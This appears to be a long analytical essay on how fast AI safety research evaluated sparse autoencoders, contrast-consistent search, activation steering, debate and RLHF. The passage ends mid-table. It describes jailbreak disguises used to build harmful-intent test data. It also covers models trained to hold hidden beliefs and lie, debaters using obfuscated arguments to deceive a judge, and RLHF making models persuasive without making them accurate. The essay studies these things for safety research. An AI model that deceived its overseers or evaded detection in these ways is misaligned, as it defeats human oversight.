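The count of 44 outputs under sparse coding gives equal weight to a paper by 27 people at Anthropic on circuit tracing and a paper by three people on a new way of enforcing sparsity. The outputs are also less independent than they look. Nanda is an author of twelve of the outputs listed in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding*, partly because he takes on about eight newcomers every six months through MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research.

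Those newcomers also make the headcount harder to interpret. Four students who each spend three months on an SAE project count as one FTE, the same as a senior researcher who spends a year on SAEs. But the students' time is worth less to the field, and some of them would have spent it learning to do research anyway. A boom made up mostly of trainees therefore took less away from other research than its headcount suggests.

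Some of the 44 papers are also evidence against the boom. The survey lists *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* both as an output of the agenda and as a critique of it. A critic who counts such papers as waste is including the work that uncovered the boom's problems. In other papers, SAEs were only a tool. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes what people reward when they rate a model's answers, which would be worth studying even if SAEs had never existed.

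The surveys also contain errors. A reader from AE Studio, which has an entry in the 2025 edition, reported that the three outputs listed there had correct links but invented titles, and suspected that a language model had made them up. The compilers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Counts of the whole field also have gaps. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which counts organisations and their staff, thought that it had missed dozens of organisations. If so, SAEs took a smaller share of the field than a count based on known organisations would imply.

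### Has SAE research shrunk since 2025?

It has probably shrunk as a share of what the best-known safety teams do. Nanda said in 2025 that the field had "corrected a fair bit". By the end of that year, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 FTEs were working on the approach his team had moved to, which uses lighter tools such as probes and steering.

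The largest documented effort on SAEs and their relatives came after the supposed end of the boom, from the company whose researchers had declared it over. In December 2025, nine months after the negative results, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, for which it had stored about 110 petabytes of activations, roughly five times as much as for the original. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain the project as a response to a "surge of recent work" that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

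Others have also continued to work on SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four public collections, including Qwen Scope, which was released in 2026 for Alibaba's Qwen models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents new SAEs trained on at most 500 million tokens, an eighth of the minimum for Gemma Scope. A university group can do research on that scale, which may be one reason it continues without the large companies' enthusiasm.

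A few papers can't show whether the total number of SAE papers is rising or falling. The obvious test would be to count those at the main machine-learning conferences in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but nobody seems to have published such a count. For now, the belief that researchers have abandoned SAEs rests mostly on what a few prominent teams said about their own plans.

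## How quickly did research on sparse autoencoders test its central claim?

The two papers that started the boom appeared in September and October 2023. Studies that compared SAEs unfavourably with simpler methods began to appear in January 2025, and that March, about eighteen months after the first paper, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving on from SAEs. That is fast for the evaluation of a new scientific instrument. But a handful of people could have run some of the same tests within the first few months, and researchers spent much of the intervening time improving scores that couldn't show whether SAEs worked.

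### The objective and its flaws

SAE research started from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. If that is right, each activation x is a sum of a few concept directions, and the sparsest accurate way of rewriting x might reveal them. Training looks for it by minimising, on average over many activations,

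‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, built from directions of fixed length and nonnegative coefficients f. The first term is the squared error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much extra error to accept for a smaller penalty.

The ambitious form of the central claim was that the directions that minimise this quantity are the concepts the network itself uses. The modest form was only that the directions help people do some useful task better than simpler methods would. Neither term in the formula measures meaning, so both forms needed evidence beyond the formula.

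The formula has faults that can be checked by hand. Suppose an activation contains a single concept at strength a, and the SAE has the right direction for it. The loss for a coefficient f is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore understates the concept's strength, and misses the concept if its strength is below λ/2. Later designs avoid this fault. TopK, for example, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active entries. Cui, Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical analysis in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* in which standard SAEs generally shrink the true features or lose them, except in extreme cases.

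Another fault is feature absorption, which occurs in Nanda's elephant example. Suppose the network represents the word "elephant" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the animal and one for "starts with E". An SAE with an entry for each needs two coefficients of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the animal entry is replaced with one that points halfway between the two directions, this entry reconstructs "elephant" perfectly with a coefficient of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Because "elephant" always starts with E, the change doesn't increase the loss on other words. Training therefore favours the merged entry, and the entry for "starts with E" stops responding to "elephant". Training also favours the merged entry in designs like TopK, because it reduces the number of active entries from two to one.

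Missing the spelling of "elephant" is harmless, but a developer might rely on an entry that seems to mean "dangerous request". If more specific entries for, say, explosives or poisons had absorbed part of it, the general entry would not activate on requests about those topics.

### From the first papers to the first comparisons

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out in September 2023. It was a modest project, and its acknowledgements list individual grants, the MATS programme and donated computing power. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Both teams studied small networks and found features that people could readily interpret, such as one for DNA sequences.

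Much of the work that followed went into better SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists seven further designs from 2024, six of which appeared between 26 April and 31 July. Their designers mostly judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. There was little evidence for or against their practical usefulness. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature in early 2025, they knew of only two published failures on practical tasks, both from 2024. In one, SAE entries separated geographical facts less well than single neurons did. In the other, SAEs did worse than simpler methods at making a model unlearn knowledge relevant to bioweapons. They also found few successes, each a detailed study of a single example.

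Nanda's team has since said that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation. It had found that SAEs did not break when applied to large models, and that some designs had lower error than others. Those six months, from October 2023 to April 2024, ended just before the rush of new designs. Most of the work on reconstruction scores came later, and the other groups doing it had no better way to interpret the scores. The team says it learned far more once it turned to proxy tasks. It now aims to find out within about two weeks whether a research direction shows any promise.

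### Detecting harmful intent

As a proxy task, Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests of a kind that the detector had not seen in training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few SAE entries would have to use concepts such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new prompts.

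The researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another, then made both harder to classify. They disguised harmful prompts with four jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show. They also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words a text contained. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different sources and used two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmful-looking prompts harmless that were not in the training data. All the main results come from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

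The score was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries, SAE probes fitted it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original SAEs had not been trained on a model's side of a conversation, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

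Another measurement helps explain the result. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat data reduced the 0.048 drop only to 0.039.

The experiment was a lopsided test of SAEs in general. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better. The team had also used SAE entries to clean the data. One entry responded to question marks, which were a clue to the label because only the harmless collection contained questions. Removing such clues presumably helped the linear probe as well, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

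The team also couldn't tell why the SAE probes did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or it may be one, but these SAEs had learned the basic concepts badly or missed some. The team guessed that there were several causes. Their practical conclusion didn't depend on the cause, because a developer who wants to catch harmful prompts has a better tool than SAE probes.

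### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

To answer the objection that one task proves little, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some were easy, such as recognising basketball players, and some were hard, such as guessing whether a headline had run on the front page. They tested whether a practitioner who already chooses among five ordinary methods, using whichever does best on validation data, would get a better final result by adding SAE probes to the options.

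With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which a few meaningful entries ought to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to nineteen times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting.

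On eight tasks with altered test data, plain logistic regression, the same kind of linear probe, generalised better than SAE probes. One SAE entry seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The entry responded to the English phrase, so its label had made it look more general than it was.

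Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that weak baselines can make SAE probes look better than they are. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological misuse. Kantamneni's team found that SAE probes using only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probe could use each entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe also had a good way to use the whole prompt. More than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline, as had several of the team's own early results in favour of SAEs.

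The negative results are not fully independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both Kantamneni and colleagues' paper and the harmful-intent study, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the harmful-intent study and the unlearning study. Both probing studies also relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a defect in those SAEs would have affected both. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. The shared authors had also built SAEs themselves, so any bias probably favoured the method.

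### Steering

The main negative result on steering came from a group with no authors in common with these. In January 2025, *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In this benchmark, a method has to make a model work a given concept into its answers. Scores depend on whether the concept appears, whether the text is fluent, and whether the answer still does what the user asked.

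*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a reply published within four months, attributes the result partly to the choice of entries. Most SAE entries either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. Choosing an entry by reading the passages that activate it therefore often produces one that steers poorly. When the researchers selected entries for their effect on the output, SAEs did better than every other activation-based method at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. Some of the other methods needed a dataset for each concept. The comparison covers only activation-based methods, so it doesn't show that SAEs steer better than a written instruction.

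Later work supports the general point but not every detail of the remedy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used a different method to choose entries and raised the average steering score on a small Qwen model from 0.171 to 0.399. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, once they had selected and labelled the entries with supervision. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a selection method that did 30.5% better than the filter from the first reply and 23.2% better than no filter. These figures imply that the earlier filter did about 6% worse than no filter, at least on the smaller Gemma model in that test.

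The quick verdict on steering was partly wrong, or at least premature, because the tests behind it paired SAEs with a poor way of selecting entries. Researchers were still improving the selection twenty months later. However, a method that needs labelled examples to find the right entry loses much of its appeal, since anyone with those examples can build a steering direction directly from them.

### Does an SAE find what is there?

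Probing and steering mainly test the modest claim. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the ambitious one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, where they trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Yet across model sizes and layers, an automated scoring system rated the resulting entries about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other quality measures were broadly similar.

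A random network still passes on information about the text it receives, so an SAE can sort that text into recognisable groups without revealing anything the network has learned to compute. SAEs may find more than this in trained models, but readable entries, which were their main appeal in 2023, are weak evidence that they do.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the ambitious claim on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated lists of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions drawn from a set of 3,200, with some directions far more common than others. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, an advantage nobody has with a real model. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, reported that SAEs recovered 9% of the true directions. In the revised version, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the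 data, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered only 7–9%. In an easier test with equally common directions, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, because recovering a common direction reduces the average error more. That is a serious fault in a safety tool, since signs of deception are presumably much rarer in ordinary text than punctuation is. The experiment still assumes that concepts occur independently, which they don't in language.

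Trained SAEs still did significantly better than the same paper's partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing a model's behaviour. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, keeping the directions completely fixed at random values lowered the editing score from 0.72 to about 0.56. The near-ties in editing on that layer came from SAEs whose directions could still move a little. On probing, even SAEs with completely fixed directions came close to trained ones, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 in one design and virtually tying at 0.70 in another. Training therefore does add something, but this shows only faintly in the standard scores. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

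### What a strong baseline shows

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to Google DeepMind's reading of its own experiment. In his view, even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested a claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he thought the arguments for that claim had been fairly weak from the start. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point about their own tests.

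Marks also distinguished two lessons people draw when a simple baseline does well. One is that the task was easier than it looked, so an SAE's earlier success on it is less impressive. The other is that interpretability of any kind is needed less often than people thought. Which lesson applies depends on the baseline. In one exercise, researchers had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, and a plain search through the training data worked well, which counts against interpretability as a whole. When a linear probe uncovers a flaw in a dataset just as an SAE did, the result mostly counts against SAEs, because linear probing is also an interpretability method.

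On this account, a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability, because nobody examines the direction it finds. If so, the probe's better performance than SAEs at detecting harmful prompts counts against interpretability in general. Critics who say the field chose the wrong interpretability method are then drawing too narrow a conclusion.

Google DeepMind's side replied that poor results on practical tasks were only part of the reason for the change of plan. SAEs had also shown several technical faults, and their successes looked contrived or came from exploratory work. A narrow defeat on the practical tasks would have been acceptable, but a wide one suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

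Both sides can be right, because they were addressing different claims. The probing results are good evidence against the modest claim for this kind of task, but weak evidence about whether SAEs divide activations correctly. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should change their views substantially. He had always treated SAEs as a form of clustering with some connection to the model's workings, and he proposed a test better suited to such a tool, in which a person reads the labels of the entries in a classifier and removes those they judge irrelevant. This could correct a classifier that relies on gender, for example, even without the labelled data that ordinary methods need. SAEs had done well at one such task, but deleting gendered words later proved effective there too.

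### What could researchers have tested by early 2024?

None of these tests needed a large team. The table gives the number of named authors, which is an upper limit on how many people ran the experiments. The dates in the third column are estimates.

| Test | Main requirements | Feasible from | Authors | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering known directions from artificial data | Small SAEs, no language model | Autumn 2023 | 6 | February 2026 |
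| SAEs on random models | Small open models, automated labelling | Autumn 2023 | 4 | January 2025 |
| Sparse probing on many datasets | Public datasets, SAEs for a capable model | Early 2024 on a small scale, August 2024 with Gemma Scope | 5 | February 2025 |
| Harmful intent with new jailbreaks | A chat model and SAEs for it | Early 2024 at a large company | 3 | March 2025 |
| Steering against baselines | Labelled SAE entries, an automated judge | Mid-2024 | 8 | January 2025 |

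The longest delay is in the first row. Researchers had tried SAEs on artificial data as early as 2022, but usually with only about twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many directions as dimensions, which is closer to practice. Raising that ratio required no new technique, and mathematicians had shown years earlier that this kind of decomposition often has no unique answer.

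The tests on real models were harder to do early, because they needed SAEs trained on a model good enough to recognise harmful intent, and Google DeepMind released its Gemma Scope SAEs only in the summer of 2024. Still, a small group could have trained its own SAEs and tried a dozen probing tasks that spring. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and open models of similar size existed in early 2024. Researchers were also beginning to ask for better tests, and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* came out in May 2024.

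The studies of unlearning, steering, random models, sparse probing and harmful intent have 21 distinct authors in total, counting only the three who wrote up the harmful-intent probes. Adding everyone else who worked on Gemma Scope brings the total to 27. Few of them can have worked on these projects full-time throughout the period. The field probably had 50 to 100 full-time researchers at its peak, so most of them weren't needed to reach the result. Some of the others built tools that the testers used, though, and nobody could have known in 2023 which 27 people would be needed. The result came when a few groups changed what they were measuring, and the small number of people involved doesn't by itself explain how quickly it came.

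The same headcount gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. If the main comparisons had come out six months earlier and everyone working on SAEs had stopped at once, the field would have saved 25 to 50 researcher-years, or $5 million to $10 million at $200,000 per researcher-year. The true figure must be a good deal lower, since many people would have had sound reasons to carry on.

### Were the early SAEs too crude for a fair test?

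Defenders can reply that an early test would have judged the method by its worst examples. The first SAEs were trained on small networks and used the penalty that shrinks coefficients. If they had lost to linear probes in January 2024, their developers could reasonably have said that better ones were coming. Google DeepMind's result gives this some support, because further training on chat data closed half the gap. The history of steering does too, because the first comparison used SAEs badly. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault from a fixable one.

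For probing, however, the improvements made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the October 2023 original to Matryoshka from December 2024, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did very slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's large advantage on artificial data didn't carry over to real activations. Testing the 2023 design would therefore probably have given much the same answer as testing its successors.

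Nobody could have known that in early 2024, so researchers had reason to run the test then and repeat it. Six new designs had appeared by the end of July. Running a fixed set of probing tasks on each design as it came out could have shown by late summer that accuracy and sparsity were improving while usefulness barely changed. If the early SAEs had been too crude, the same tasks would have shown the newer ones catching up. Crudeness is no objection to the experiment on artificial data, because researchers can make the problem as easy as they like and see whether the method solves even an easy version.

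A failed test can also help people who still believe in a method. After SAEs did badly at unlearning, the researchers who ran that experiment joined others in building SAEBench, a public benchmark for new SAE designs that includes a version of the unlearning test.

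## How quickly were other alignment methods confirmed or ruled out?

Other alignment methods took very different amounts of time to confirm or rule out. Researchers needed about a year to show that contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't reliably find what a model knows, and about as long to show that steering often fails on individual inputs. Debate, a method for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors, was proposed in 2018, and its main claim is still unresolved in 2026. Researchers showed that RLHF works as a training method well before anyone had properly assessed it as a solution to the alignment problem. The number of researchers mattered less than whether the claim was precise, whether there was something simple to compare the method with, and whether the models of the time were good enough for a test.

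### Contrast-consistent search

A developer who wants to train a lie detector needs statements labelled true or false, but nobody can label claims that only a superhuman system could check. Burns and colleagues proposed to use logic in place of labels. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). A linear probe reads the model's activations on each version and gives a probability p that the version is true. Training then minimises, on average over many such pairs,

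[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term on the right pushes the smaller probability toward zero. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 is consistent but has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word.

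Burns and colleagues claimed that truth has this kind of consistency and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it. On ten datasets, averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model remained accurate at 83.8%. That was the most exciting result for anyone worried about deception, but it came from a single model, because the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the others.

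*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Fabien Roger, 2023), the first detailed replication, appeared three months after the original paper. Roger added a baseline missing from the original, a probe with random weights, and found that such probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This is partly because the loss doesn't distinguish "true" from "false". The scoring rule therefore swaps all the answers whenever accuracy falls below 50%, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%. Roger also trained a series of CCS probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found that the twentieth was nearly as accurate as the first. If the model had a single direction for its beliefs, CCS could not identify which of the twenty it was.

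On new data, some of the probes had a higher loss than a probe that answers 0.4 to everything, whose loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. One of the method's inventors replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% means five times fewer errors, and that twenty directions that sort statements in the same way would be equivalent for his purposes. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the directions sort statements by truth.

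In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (June 2023) tested CCS on simple factual sentences and their negations, the kind of example its inventors had used to explain it. On a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 of being true and sentences with one 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction step should have prevented.

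Probes trained with labels did badly too. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on true and false statements. The networks scored 83% on scientific facts from a collection they had not seen, but 41% on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts to only 53%. A probe trained with labels can therefore be hard to beat on a given benchmark without having found truth.

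They argue more generally that coherence can't single out truth. For example, the opposite of "x is true and most people believe it" is "x is false or most people don't believe it", and the two probabilities add up to 1, just as those for "true" and "false" do. The same holds for "true and in the textbooks", and for any number of other properties that are useful for a language model to track.

Farquhar and colleagues gave a short proof of this in December 2023. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, and no probe can do better, even one that tracks the truth.

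The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them, so the experiments matter as much. In one, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. CCS was supposed to identify the positive reviews, but its accuracy fell to 50%. In many runs the probe sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. On texts about companies, nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's answer, and those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. On other topics, the probes were mostly right.

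That failure is directly relevant to the intended use. A strong model presumably represents what various people believe, because doing so helps it predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can pass a consistency test as easily as the facts.

At least eight sets of researchers examined CCS in its first year, and they mostly found different problems. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, from August 2023, showed that the method could fail when most of the training questions had the same answer. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, looked into why it did poorly on models that predict text word by word, as nearly all current chatbots do. Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found a different loss that seemed to do slightly better. Farquhar and colleagues note that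 another researcher had pointed out in May 2023 that, in the original paper's own results, a standard statistical technique applied to the same pairs of activations was already 97–98% as effective as CCS. The method's performance therefore came mostly from the pairs rather than the logical loss.

Small groups still use and repair CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained thirty probes on each of nine datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 100% on comparisons of numbers to about chance on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on some datasets a probe's accuracy depended heavily on its random start. They show that CCS is unreliable when a dataset's pairs fail to isolate a single contrasting feature, and that the confidence term pulls the probe toward the directions in which activations vary most, which helps explain why CCS picks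 up whatever is most prominent. Their version is about as accurate and has an exact solution, so it needs no random start. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still presents CCS as a way to extract a model's latent factual beliefs, two years after the proof.

Nobody has met the goal by other means either. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that searches for labels the model can predict from one another. It scored 90.9% on a test about common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. But in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), including Roger, found that newer methods share the old weakness. When a prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted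 them by political leaning. The researchers warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

Lie detection in general is in a similar state. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they wrote. Detectors that read activations had worked on models that were only told to lie, and had worked better on more capable ones, but they did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the test favoured beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUC of 0.82, and that Anthropic's best technique raised this only to 0.88.

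### Steering

Activation steering was based on the claim that a single direction in a model's activations could reliably change its behaviour. In the most common method, a researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as flattery. She records the model's activations for both answers, then averages the differences across questions to get a vector v. While the model is running, she adds λv to its activations, where λ sets the strength. Several groups reported in 2023 that steering made models more or less honest, flattering or positive in sentiment.

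These early evaluations mostly measured average effects, which can hide frequent failures. Suppose steering raises a model's preference for the target answer by 3 points on 60 out of 100 inputs and lowers it by 2 points on the other 40. The average effect is +1, so the method seems to work even though it backfires on 40% of the inputs.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (July 2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets and two chat models. They varied the steering strength, λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how fast the model's preference for the target answer rose on each input. On several datasets, that preference fell as λ increased for almost half the inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

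Part of the explanation is that steering depended on which letter labelled the target answer. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers had balanced the data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B". Models were still easier to steer toward it when it was "B" in one dataset and when it was "A" in another. The vectors carried over reasonably well to new prompts, but less well when the new prompt changed how the model behaved before steering. This is a limitation for safety work, which usually aims to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

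About a year after the first demonstrations, researchers had found that steering works on some behaviours and some inputs but not others. Later work has tried to predict which. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports two measurements that help, both of which can be computed before steering. The first is how closely the differences in activations between the two kinds of answer, taken question by question, point in the same direction as their average. If their directions vary widely, the average represents none of them well. The second is how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate.

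This suits how people now use steering, which is for narrow jobs where somebody can inspect the outcome, such as suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. Steering in its current form is unsuitable as a safeguard that has to work in every one of a million conversations, and this was clear from the results for individual inputs, without a larger study.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong AI system argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. The judge only needs to follow the one step on which the debaters finally disagree, not the whole argument.

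They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose one player claims that White can force a win from some position in an enormous board game. A judge could never check every line of play, but if the other player picks the best replies and the two play it out, the judge only has to look at the final position. With perfect debaters, a judge who can handle only quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes many problems thought to be far too hard to solve quickly. Real debaters aren't perfect, and it was an open question whether the result would hold for them.

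Language models in 2018 couldn't argue, so OpenAI's researchers experimented with human debaters. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they had found in this work, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents an argument of, say, a hundred plausible steps. Its opponent knows the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one step is wrong, but can't tell which. If only one step is wrong, attacking a step at random exposes the flaw one time in a hundred. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

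Proper tests of judges' accuracy came later still. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reviews the early ones. A 2022 study found that debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read, but a 2023 study using the same collection of questions found that it did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Among judges who couldn't read the text, language models were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it, while people were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it.

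Those gains are large, but the set-up favoured debate. The debaters could show the judge short verified quotations from the hidden text, so some of the improvement may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. The judge also lacked only information, so the experiment didn't test whether debate helps a judge who is less capable than the debaters, as a supervisor of a superhuman system would be. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, therefore tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than having a single AI argue for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but gave mixed results on tasks where the debaters and judge had the same information.

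The theory has also advanced. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out four claims a developer would have to defend to argue that a system trained through debate is safe. The basic version applies only in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster. In the same year, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague published a form of debate designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, with a proof that holds under certain assumptions. Experiments are again needed to test whether real arguments satisfy those assumptions.

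Recent experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is favourable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with language models. It used ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. The people corrected their mistakes after debates, but the weaker models didn't. If that holds up, it supports debate but casts doubt on the quickest way of studying it, which is to use weak models as cheap substitutes for human judges. A method could look worse than it is because these models learn less from an argument than people would.

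### RLHF

RLHF should be judged in two ways, the first being as a method of training models on people's ratings. It worked in the first paper, in 2017, on simulated robots and video games. Confirming that it worked on language models took another three to five years. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and after that there was little serious doubt that the method worked.

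The claim that RLHF solves alignment is harder to date, since Christiano, who did much of the early work, never made it. Casper and colleagues published the fullest early assessment of RLHF in 2023, six years after the method appeared. Evidence on a central worry came later, in work cited by Canavan and colleagues, where RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. This is a good reason to expect problems on tasks that people can't judge, but experiments on today's models can't show how bad those problems will be.

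### Did more researchers mean a faster verdict?

The table splits RLHF into its two claims. The staffing figures are the rough estimates in Arb Research's surveys.

| Claim | Proposed | What changed opinion | Time taken | Researchers | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS finds what a model knows | December 2022 | Tests on negated sentences, then a proof | 7–12 months | At least 8 groups, under 15 full-time equivalents | Ruled out as a general truth detector, still in small-scale use |
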